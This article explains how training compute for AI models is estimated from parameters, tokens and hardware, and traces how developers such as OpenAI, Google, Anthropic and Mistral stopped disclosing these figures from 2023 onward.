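# Declining disclosure of training details by frontier AI developers and its effect on compute tracking

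## What training compute is and which published figures reveal it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is the usual measure of a training effort's size. Outsiders could once work it out from the papers that introduced large models, which until about 2022 usually stated the model's size, the amount of training data and the hardware. OpenAI left all three out of its March 2023 report on GPT-4, and most leading developers have since done much the same.

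The main public tracker of training compute is Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021. When a developer doesn't publish a total, Epoch AI tries to calculate one from what the developer did publish, usually with one of two short formulas that anyone with the right inputs can use.

### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) describe a model as a large quantity of parameters arranged in a certain way, called the architecture. Training exposes the model to data and adjusts the parameters a little at a time. The data is mainly text, which software first cuts into words or pieces of words called tokens.

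Every adjustment takes arithmetic, nearly all of it multiplication and addition. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one such operation on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. Training compute is a total number of FLOP, but chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second, which causes confusion. Heim and Koessler give the example of the A100, an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, or 19 followed by nineteen zeros.

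Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training shifts the parameters towards answers that score well. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts pretraining at 90 to 99% of training compute when EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning and on synthetic data, which is training text written by other models. Both can use a lot of compute that a count of pretraining alone misses.

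Sources disagree on how much of this belongs in the total, so two honest totals for the same model can differ. Heim and Koessler wanted to count pretraining only, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1%. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, asks developers of the largest models to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data, unless that data is publicly accessible. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's own Joint Research Centre, leaned towards leaving synthetic data out, though they noted that the AI Act's text suggests including it.

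There is more agreement about failed experiments, which the Commission and Erben and colleagues both exclude. Both count the final training run, the one that produces the released model. This makes training compute a poor guide to what a company spends on research. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, noted that developers often need many attempts before the final run. Their only indication of how much compute this takes came from an automated search for better model designs, in which exploration used roughly as much compute as the final training.

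### Counting from parameters and tokens

The more widely used formula needs only two published figures:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from counting the operations each parameter requires when the model processes one token in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets out the count. In the forward pass, the model reads the token and makes its prediction. It multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter.

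The backward pass then calculates how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. It takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that at each layer, the computer has to calculate both how the error depends on that layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that the calculation can continue into the previous layer. Each of these calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP to the forward pass's 2.

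GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, shows how easy this used to be. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so:

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

An appendix to the paper gives the total as 3.14 × 10^23. The small gap is due to rounding, since the appendix uses a more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues used the same formula, so the match shows that any reader could repeat OpenAI's calculation, but it is not independent evidence that the formula is accurate.

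The formula is an approximation, mainly because it omits part of the compute used for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to others in the text. That compute grows with the length of the text as well as the size of the model. Brown and colleagues left it out because it was typically less than 10% of the total for the models they examined. Erben and colleagues checked the formula against a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta had published the necessary details. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. They warn that the formula would stop working if developers came to train mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more.

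Confusing total parameters with active ones can cause a bigger error. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. Parameters in the idle experts are not used in computation for that token, so the formula needs the number of active parameters, meaning those used for any one token. A developer that publishes only the total leaves out this number. Google's translation model GShard had 619 billion parameters, about 3.5 times as many as GPT-3. According to Patterson and colleagues, only 0.25% of them were active for each token, and training took 1.33 × 10^22 FLOP, about a twenty-fourth of GPT-3's total. Using all 619 billion in the formula would overstate GShard's compute by a factor of about 400.

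### Counting from chips and time

The other formula ignores the model and looks at the machines:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

The number of chips and the length of the run have to come from the developer. The manufacturer's data sheet lists the chip's peak speed, but this depends on the number format because chips work faster on less precise numbers. Erben and colleagues note that switching from a 16-bit format to an 8-bit one typically doubles the speed.

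Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and some calculations cannot begin until others finish. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20 to 60% for language models. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the institute's guide to filling its database, puts typical large runs at 30 to 50%.

The hardware figures published for GPT-3 don't independently confirm OpenAI's total of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, because the training time was calculated from that total. OpenAI told Patterson and colleagues that its Nvidia V100 chips averaged 24.6 trillion FLOP per second while training the model, about 20% of their peak of 125 trillion. Patterson and colleagues took the number of chips, 10,000, from an Nvidia press release. They then calculated a training time of 14.8 days by dividing OpenAI's published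 total by the combined speed of those chips, so multiplying the figures back together gives the same total.

T5, a Google language model from 2019, is a better test. Most of Patterson's co-authors worked at Google and had the actual records, which showed 512 chips running for 20 days at a measured 45.6 trillion FLOP per second each, or about 4.05 × 10^22 FLOP in total. Brown and colleagues had separately estimated T5's training compute from its 11 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. They multiplied by 3 instead of 6, since T5 uses only half its parameters for each token, and got 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The hardware figure is about 23% higher. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods typically agree within a factor of two, even when the person estimating has to guess some inputs.

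Epoch AI prefers the parameter formula when it has a choice, because hardware estimates usually require a guess at utilisation, which few developers publish. When Epoch AI analysed how much larger clusters, faster chips and longer runs each contributed to the growth in training compute, it had utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware formula to regulators. It counts all the computation the chips perform, including reinforcement learning, without requiring developers to describe their training method. It also uses less sensitive information than architecture and dataset size, which developers tend to regard as trade secrets. If that is right, a company could reveal its training compute fairly precisely while keeping most of its training details secret.

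### What one missing figure does

Both formulas multiply their inputs, so uncertainty in one input carries over in full to the result. Suppose a developer states that a model has 200 billion active parameters but discloses nothing about the data, and outsiders know only that the number of training tokens is between 5 and 20 trillion. Their estimate of training compute would then range from 6 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of four. The EU's legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP falls inside that range, so outsiders could not tell whether the model exceeded it. If the parameter count is also uncertain, say between 100 and 400 billion, the range widens to between 3 × 10^24 and 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of sixteen. For comparison, the Commission expects developers' own estimates to be accurate to within 30%.

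A bigger model does not always take more compute to train, because compute also depends on the number of training tokens. In one example from the Commission's guidelines, a model with a sixth of the parameters of another used 1.7 times the compute. The smaller model, which is unnamed, had 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The larger had 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

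When compute is estimated from hardware, the size of the error depends on which figure is missing. An unknown utilisation rate adds little error because the rate is typically between 30 and 50%. OpenAI's blog post on ImageGPT, a 2020 image model, reported roughly 2,500 V100-days for the largest version, the equivalent of one V100 chip running for 2,500 days. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation and estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Assuming 50% utilisation would raise the estimate to 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1.7 times as much.

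The number format can matter more. The paper for MedBERT, a small medical model, omits it, and Epoch AI estimates that the format and a related hardware setting could change the result fourfold. The number of chips is the hardest to guess. Erben and colleagues list 16,384 Nvidia H100s for Llama 3.1 405B and 2,048 H800s for DeepSeek V3, a leading Chinese model released a few months later. Guessing the size of one cluster from the other would have produced an eightfold error.

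When a developer publishes a model's total training compute, no estimate is needed. Epoch AI enters the published figure directly in its database, but outsiders cannot check it without the inputs used to calculate it.

### Who uses the figures

People want these numbers mainly because training compute gives some indication of a model's abilities before anyone has tested it. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly and predictably as compute grows, as long as model size and data grow with it. Formulas fitted to this pattern are called scaling laws. The link between lower error and useful or dangerous abilities is less predictable, and better training methods keep reducing the compute a given ability requires.

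That is why Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but should not use it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by major AI developers, similarly treats compute as a useful stand-in for capabilities in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, until there are better ways to measure them directly.

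Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate. Forecasters extend this trend, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected how many models would pass the legal thresholds by the end of 2028. Economists estimate the rough cost of training by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the price per chip-hour. Patterson and colleagues used chip counts and hours to estimate electricity use, and put GPT-3's training at 1,287 megawatt-hours.

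*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025), a proposal by safety researchers, includes expected compute, in FLOP, among the facts that companies could give to the public or to trusted partners, such as their home governments, before a frontier training run begins. This is meant to give others time to prepare for what the model might be able to do.

Much of this work draws on Epoch AI's free database, which the Stanford AI Index and the UK government cite. By late November 2026 it covered more than 3,700 models, going back to 1950. Epoch AI lists each model's parameter count, dataset size, hardware and training compute where it can find or estimate them, with a confidence label for how far off the numbers might be.

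## 2018 to 2022: papers that reported parameters, tokens and hardware

Between 2018 and 2022, companies that trained large language models usually described them in papers. Most of these papers gave both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens.

### Five large models

The table below covers five of the largest language models of the period. OpenAI described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, introduced Gopher in *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) and Chinchilla in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). Microsoft and Nvidia described Megatron-Turing NLG, which they built jointly, in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022). Google published its paper on PaLM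 in 2022. TPUs are Google's own AI chips. The last column is 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Hardware | Stated compute (FLOP) | Formula (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | V100s, number not given | 3.14 × 10^23 | 3.15 × 10^23 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 4,096 TPUv3 chips for 920 hours | 6.31 × 10^23 | 5.04 × 10^23 |
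| Megatron-Turing NLG (2022) | 530 billion | 270 billion | Supercomputer with 4,480 A100s | Not given | 8.59 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | TPUv3 and TPUv4 chips, number not given | Same as Gopher, put at 5.76 × 10^23 | 5.88 × 10^23 |
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | 780 billion | 6,144 TPUv4 chips | 2.56 × 10^24 | 2.53 × 10^24 |

PaLM's stated total is only about 1% above the result of the formula:

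6 × (540 × 10^9) × (780 × 10^9) = 2.53 × 10^24 FLOP

The difference is attention, which Google's figure includes.

Gopher's stated total is 25% higher than the formula gives. To save memory on the chips, DeepMind's software discarded some intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculated them during the backward pass. Rae and colleagues estimated this extra work at 33%, more than enough to explain the gap, and included it because they wanted the total to reflect how training worked in practice. Hoffmann and colleagues left it out and gave 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP for the same model, so DeepMind published two totals for one training run that differ by about 10%.

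The hardware figures support the higher total, 6.31 × 10^23 FLOP. Spread over 4,096 chips and 920 hours, that comes to about 46.5 trillion FLOP per second per chip, close to the 45.6 trillion Google had measured on the same type of chip when it trained T5.

Smith and colleagues gave no compute total for Megatron-Turing NLG, but they published enough to calculate one in two ways. The formula gives 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP. In their timings, 3,360 chips, each performing 113 trillion FLOP per second, took 44.4 seconds to process a batch of about 3.9 million tokens. This works out to roughly 4.3 trillion FLOP per token, or 1.16 × 10^24 FLOP for the 270 billion tokens used in training. The second result is about 35% higher, probably because the chips were again repeating part of the forward pass. When developers published this much, the main uncertainty was which operations to count.

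The papers also included many details that don't help estimate compute but are useful to anyone training a model. Smith and colleagues named all 15 of their datasets, with the number of tokens in each and how many times the model went through it. Rae and colleagues listed the share of training text that came from each of six sources, from 48% for their main collection of web pages to 2% for Wikipedia. They also reported that they had stored Gopher's parameters in a low-precision format to save memory, and later found that this made the model somewhat worse. DeepMind kept a higher-precision copy of the parameters when it trained Chinchilla.

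Developers sometimes published training figures without releasing the model. DeepMind intended Chinchilla for its own researchers and stated in the paper that it would not make the model public. The figures also sometimes appeared long after training. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020 but did not publish the paper until December 2021, so outsiders learned of the run a year after it ended.

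### OPT and BLOOM

Two projects in 2022 also shared the models themselves. In one, Meta released OPT-175B, which had as many parameters as GPT-3, on 3 May 2022 under a non-commercial licence. *OPT* (2022) includes a model card and a data card, which are structured summaries of the model and its training data. Meta also put its code in a public repository.

Meta also published the logbook of the training run, in which its engineers recorded hardware failures and restarts as they happened. Papers usually describe such problems briefly, if at all. Failures and restarts matter for estimates based on hardware because a run that keeps stopping uses more chip time for the same amount of training.

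BigScience, an international research collaboration coordinated by the AI company Hugging Face, trained BLOOM on a public supercomputer in France. Anyone could download the model's 176 billion parameters. *BLOOM* (2022) lists its contributors by the work they did. The engineering group includes at least four people who also worked on Megatron-Turing NLG, two from Microsoft and two from Nvidia, so both companies evidently let some of their specialists help build a similar public model.

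### Why companies published

Companies rarely explained why they published so much, so the reasons are partly guesswork. Academic norms were probably one reason, since many of the researchers came from a field in which people earn credit by publishing. Researchers also needed figures to support their claims. Smith and colleagues, for example, presented their model as the largest of its type, with three times as many parameters as GPT-3, which they could hardly have done without disclosing its size.

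Papers also helped with recruitment by showing researchers what they could work on and that they would get credit for it. OpenAI advertised jobs in a 2018 post about the growth of training compute, inviting readers to join the company if they wanted AI progress to benefit everyone.

Developers also had little revenue to protect. DeepMind built Gopher and Chinchilla for research, and OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 only after publishing the paper. Training budgets were also small by later standards. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a rough estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3. If low commercial stakes were the main reason for openness, companies should have become more secretive as their models began to earn serious money. The timing of the later decline in disclosure fits this explanation, but other things changed in the same years.

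### What was already missing

Even detailed papers had gaps. The GPT-3 paper names the type of chip but not how many OpenAI used or for how long.

The description of GPT-3's training data is also uneven. In an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI explained how it filtered web pages, including the rule for keeping or discarding each one. For two other datasets, Books1 and Books2, it gave only their sizes, 12 billion and 55 billion tokens, and the description "internet-based books corpora". Each supplied 8% of the training mix, or about 24 billion of the 300 billion tokens. The origin of these books later became an issue in copyright lawsuits against OpenAI. The omission doesn't affect estimates of training compute, which depend on the number of tokens and not their source.

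In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, but it still published the model's size. It disclosed less about the GPT-3.5 models of 2022, which it released without a full paper. One of them became the basis for ChatGPT that November. OpenAI said when and on whose computers it had trained that model, but did not publish its parameter count, training tokens or training compute. Outsiders therefore had to guess at these figures several months before the GPT-4 report came out.

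### What the figures made possible

Developers used one another's published figures. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper includes a table of training compute for eight versions of GPT-3 and nine models from Google and Facebook. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the sizes and token counts of five earlier language models and found that four had been trained on about 300 billion tokens each, although those four ranged from 175 to 530 billion parameters. Their scaling law implied that such models were too large for the compute used to train them.

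DeepMind trained Chinchilla with a quarter of Gopher's parameters on more than four times as many tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. DeepMind published the result, so other developers could use it to change their own training plans.

Published figures also let researchers measure how quickly training compute was growing. The first well-known attempt was OpenAI's 2018 post "AI and Compute". OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. Compute increased about 300,000-fold from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program.

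That trend was based on 15 systems. OpenAI included only those whose developers had given enough information for an estimate, so all 15 estimates depended in some way on developers' own numbers. In most cases, OpenAI counted the operations from a description of the model and its training. For what it called a "significant minority", it had to work from the number of chips and the training time, usually assuming 33% utilisation. Because the original researchers were free to answer, OpenAI could also confirm most of the estimates with them.

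OpenAI's post shows compute calculations for 11 systems. Four use only the chips and training time, two use only a count of operations, and five use both methods. For those five, the two results differ by at most about 50%. OpenAI aimed to be accurate within a factor of two or three.

When OpenAI's researchers extended the analysis back to 1959, they found that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012. Many older papers left out details of the computers used, so the researchers aimed only to get each of the older estimates right to within a factor of ten.

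Jaime Sevilla, now the director of Epoch AI, and colleagues assembled a much larger dataset of 123 systems, going back to 1952. They used the developer's own compute total where a paper gave one and otherwise followed OpenAI's methods. They did not report in the paper how many of the 123 totals came directly from developers, though their public dataset explains each estimate. They expected most estimates to be within a factor of two of the truth.

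| Period and systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, all systems | About 21 months | About 1.5-fold |
| 2010 to 2022, excluding the largest systems | About 6 months | About 4-fold |
| Late 2015 to 2022, largest systems | About 10 months | About 2.3-fold |

The data are consistent with OpenAI's, although these rates look much slower. For the years OpenAI had studied, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. Growth may have slowed after 2017, but they preferred the explanation that a few companies had started spending far more than everyone else in late 2015. OpenAI had put these companies' unusually large systems in the same trend as ordinary ones, which made growth look faster.

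The growth rate for the largest systems is the least certain. It is based on only 16 models, and the true doubling time could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 17 months. Adding a few models can greatly change the estimate. When Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's list in 2021, he found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. By his estimate, GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which was three years older.

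Sevilla and colleagues also warned that they had less data on closed commercial systems. They suggested several reasons why the largest systems might have grown more slowly than the rest, including a global chip shortage, the difficulty of building big enough clusters, and the possibility that companies had trained larger models without publishing the results. Published figures could not settle the matter, because they would be the same whether companies had kept larger training runs secret or never carried them out.

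## 2023 and 2024: the GPT-4 report and the spread of non-disclosure

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a 98-page document that included a "system card" on the model's risks. Section 2 of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as reasons for giving no further details of the architecture (including the model's size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method.

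This left outsiders without the inputs for either formula or a compute total from OpenAI. OpenAI planned to share more details with unnamed third parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

OpenAI did disclose a little about training. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token in public and licensed data, most of it from before September 2021, and then fine-tuned it using human ratings of its answers. The company was more specific where the training data could distort a test score. It had deliberately included part of the training set for GSM-8K, a test of school mathematics. It had also accidentally included portions of another benchmark, BIG-bench, so it left out those results.

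Most of the document is about what GPT-4 could do. OpenAI reported results on more than 30 exams, including a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% of test takers, and a score of 86.4% on MMLU, where Chinchilla had scored 67.6% a year earlier. It described the model's errors and the work of more than 50 outside experts who tried to make it misbehave. It also charted how well it had predicted GPT-4's performance from smaller models, but it set GPT-4's training compute to 1, so the charts show the smaller models' compute only as fractions of GPT-4's. The closing list of contributors names the people who handled "compute cluster scaling" and "training run babysitting", but the document doesn't give the size of the cluster or the length of the run.

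Some later readers saw this as progress. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, credits the company with setting a precedent by presenting benchmark results, safety disclosures and limitations together. This credit and the complaint that OpenAI had stopped explaining how it built its models can both be true, because developers were publishing more about how their models behaved and less about how they were trained.

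### How OpenAI explained the decision

OpenAI's staff talked mainly about competition. An hour after the GPT-4 announcement, Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, declined to discuss the model's size with MIT Technology Review and added, "It's pretty competitive out there" (*GPT-4 is bigger and better than ChatGPT—but OpenAI won’t say why*, 2023).

In The Verge's *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, he also told Vincent that GPT-4 had taken nearly everyone at OpenAI a very long time to build and that many other companies wanted to do the same. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" but would become more important as models grew more capable of causing harm.

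When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He expected it to become obvious within a few years that open-sourcing AI was unwise. His answer did not distinguish between releasing a model and publishing details about it. OpenAI had published GPT-3's size and training compute without ever letting people download the model, so reasons for withholding a model do not necessarily justify withholding such figures.

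Kahn (2023) reported the same order of priorities in the Fortune article *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*. Sutskever said that OpenAI was withholding details primarily because it did not want rivals to replicate GPT-4 quickly, and he described safety as a future reason for doing so.

Two of his colleagues told Kahn slightly more. Jakub Pachocki attributed some of GPT-4's improved accuracy to its larger size and larger amount of pretraining data. This suggests that both inputs to the parameter formula had increased, but outsiders had no GPT-3.5 figures to compare them with. Ryan Lowe said OpenAI had spent about six months fine-tuning GPT-4 after pretraining, which would mean that pretraining ended around September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

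### What critics objected to

Researchers' first complaint was that they could not check OpenAI's work. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face told Vice (*OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy*) that as a scientist she found it hard to rely on results she could not verify or replicate. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, called the title "technical report" misleading because the document had no technical details.

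Other critics worried about the training data. In *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, a widely shared Twitter thread, Schmidt (2023) argued that people need to know what biases a model has absorbed to decide where not to use it. Ben Schmidt, who worked at Nomic AI, a company that makes tools for exploring datasets, had reason to distrust OpenAI's choices. OpenAI had used Reddit upvotes to pick out good web pages for GPT-2, and Schmidt's team had easily found awful material in a public recreation of that dataset.

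Vincent reported that William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI had every right to keep its methods secret. He objected that outside researchers could not suggest fixes when the model went wrong. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but said such decisions should not be left to individual companies. She wanted agreed practices and independent scrutiny.

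Few of these objections depended on knowing GPT-4's training compute. Publishing the total would not have answered Schmidt's objection and would have done little to answer Falcon's. The exception was Luccioni's complaint, also in Vice, that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the emissions from training. Without that total, nobody could estimate GPT-4's electricity use as Patterson and colleagues had estimated GPT-3's.

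### What other developers published

Kambhampati expected other companies to follow OpenAI's example. The table compares PaLM, from 2022, with GPT-4 and some of the main later models. A dash means the developer gave no figure when it introduced the model.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Hardware | Duration | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (April 2022) | 540 billion | 780 billion | 6,144 TPUv4 chips | 1,200 hours, plus 336 hours on half the chips | 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP |
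| GPT-4 (March 2023) | – | – | – | – | – |
| PaLM 2 (May 2023) | Fewer than PaLM | – | TPUv4, number not given | – | More than PaLM |
| Claude 2 (July 2023) | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 1.0 (December 2023) | Smallest models only: 1.8 and 3.25 billion | – | TPUv4 and TPUv5e, numbers not given | "A matter of weeks" for the middle size | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B (December 2023) | 46.7 billion, 12.9 billion active | – | – | – | – |
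| Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) | – | – | TPUv4, number not given | – | Less than Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
| Mistral Large (February 2024) | – | – | – | – | – |
| Claude 3 (March 2024) | – | – | Amazon and Google cloud hardware | – | – |

### From PaLM to PaLM 2

Google's two PaLM models, released 13 months apart, show the change most clearly. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) announced the first in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, a post on Google's research blog that gave its parameter count, number of chips and hardware utilisation. They described the utilisation, 57.8%, as the highest yet for a language model of that scale. They also reported that 22% of the training data was in languages other than English and 5% was code.

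Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president at Google DeepMind, announced PaLM 2 in May 2023. *Introducing PaLM 2* (Ghahramani, 2023) listed four sizes, called Gecko, Otter, Bison and Unicorn, but gave no parameter counts. TechCrunch reported that the only technical details Google provided at the launch were that it had used its JAX software and TPU v4 chips.

Google also published a technical report, which disclosed that the largest PaLM 2 model was significantly smaller than the largest PaLM but took more compute to train (Synced, 2023). Given PaLM's published figures, PaLM 2 therefore had fewer than 540 billion parameters and took more than 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP. By the parameter formula, a smaller model can only use more compute if it trains on more tokens, so Google must have used more than 780 billion. These comparisons don't put an upper limit on the compute, which could have been slightly more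 than PaLM's or ten times as much. Outsiders had no specific numbers until CNBC published leaked ones the following week.

At PaLM 2's launch, Ghahramani told reporters that parameter count was "not really a useful way of thinking about the capabilities of models", and that people should judge models by using them. Chinchilla's win over the larger Gopher supported his point, but it was also a reason to publish the number of training tokens alongside the parameter count. Google withheld both figures, though it advertised PaLM 2's smaller size as an improvement in efficiency.

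### Gemini

*Gemini* (2023) describes Google's next flagship family, which consisted of Ultra, Pro and Nano, from largest to smallest. It gives parameter counts only for the two versions of Nano, which Google designed to run on phones and similar devices. Google probably published these counts because a model's size determines whether it fits in a device's memory.

Google said it trained Gemini Ultra on "a large fleet" of TPUv4 chips in several data centres. It installs these chips in groups of 4,096, called SuperPods, and it used more than one SuperPod for Ultra, keeping a few chips in each as spares. Google therefore probably used close to 8,000 chips or more, but it gave no maximum.

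Google did disclose that "goodput" for its largest training job rose from 85% to 97%. It defined goodput as the share of elapsed time spent computing useful new training steps, so the figure measures how little time the run lost to breakdowns and restarts. Chips can be making progress 97% of the time while running at less than half their peak speed, so high goodput doesn't imply high utilisation, though the two are easily confused.

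Google also disclosed how it had chosen the number of tokens for its largest models, which was by following Hoffmann and colleagues' approach. Chinchilla had about 20 training tokens for every parameter. If Google arrived at the same ratio, then for a model with N parameters:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

Publishing the parameter count would therefore have come close to revealing the compute, even with the token count withheld. Google trained its smaller models on more tokens relative to their size, as a Meta paper had recommended. Google was still benefiting from other researchers' published findings on model size and data when it stopped publishing its own numbers.

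Google disclosed less about Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024. It described the model as a mixture of experts but published neither the total nor the active parameter count. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), a paper by Google researchers, says that the company trained 1.5 Pro and all other Gemini models on TPUv4 chips in several data centres. This conflicts with the Gemini 1.0 report, which also lists TPUv5e chips.

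Google disclosed more about small models that anyone could download. *Gemma* (2024), published soon after Gemini 1.5, reports that the company used 4,096 TPUv5e chips for the 7B model and 512 for the 2B model. Google evidently had no general objection to publishing chip counts, but it withheld them for its most valuable models.

### Claude and Mistral

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, had published no detailed paper on a flagship model for comparison. For Claude 2, it disclosed none of the five figures in the table and described the training data only in general terms. DailyAI summarised the data as websites, licensed datasets and user data from early 2023.

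When Anthropic released Claude 2.1, it said the model was not a new base model, so it was adding an appendix to the Claude 2 document instead of writing a new one. Readers counting training runs could therefore tell that the new version number did not mean another pretraining run.

Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* names Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as the providers of the hardware Anthropic used and lists some of the software, but it doesn't give the number of chips. Anthropic covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, in an addendum to the same document.

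Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, began by releasing its models for download. It made Mixtral 8x7B available to anyone and published the model's total and active parameter counts, but not the number of training tokens, so the parameter formula gives only a rate of about 7.7 × 10^22 FLOP per trillion tokens. Mistral then offered its next flagship, Mistral Large, only as a paid service, through its own platform and Microsoft's, and did not disclose its size. It partly reversed course in July 2024, when it released Mistral Large 2 for researchers to download and gave its size as 123 billion parameters, but it still did not publish the number of training tokens.

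### Competing explanations

The best-supported explanation is that training details had become commercially valuable. OpenAI's staff gave this as their main reason, and CNBC's *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* (2023) reported that both Google and OpenAI attributed their silence to competition. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, thought this was the only reason, writing on Twitter that OpenAI was "just protecting their place in the market".

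OpenAI and Google disclosed less about the models they launched as products. Unlike GPT-3, GPT-4 was on sale to paying customers as soon as OpenAI announced it. Google had presented PaLM as research, but on the day it introduced PaLM 2, it announced more than 25 products and features that used the model.

Events inside Google also point to competition. In February 2023, the company's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff to share papers only after Google had turned the work into products, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Dean said that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. The Post's account of the meeting came from two unnamed people. This rule does not fully explain the missing figures, because PaLM 2 was already in products when Google published the model's report. Google must also have decided what the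 report could contain.

ChatGPT's success cannot be the whole commercial explanation either. OpenAI had already not disclosed the size of its GPT-3.5 models earlier in 2022, when it was selling access to its models but had no hit product.

The other companies were more likely responding to the same pressures as OpenAI, and encouraged by its example, than simply copying it. No company said that it was following OpenAI, and both Google and Anthropic had started to restrict publication before the GPT-4 report came out. Dean spoke to his staff at Google in February, and Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which explained that the company generally did not publish research on making models more capable, appeared on 8 March, six days before GPT-4. Still, Kambhampati's prediction came true within two months, and each company that withheld details probably made it easier for the next to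 defend doing the same.

The idea that OpenAI feared lawsuits came from outsiders. Schmidt doubted that competition and safety were the only reasons, since hiding the training data made it harder for people to sue over the use of their work. Artists were already suing Stability AI, whose image generator was trained on a public dataset that they could search for their own pictures. When Vincent asked Sutskever about this, Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out having used pirated material. Legal risk is a plausible reason to hide where data came from, but a weak reason to hide parameters, chips or total compute, because an author could not use those details to find out whether a company had used a particular book.

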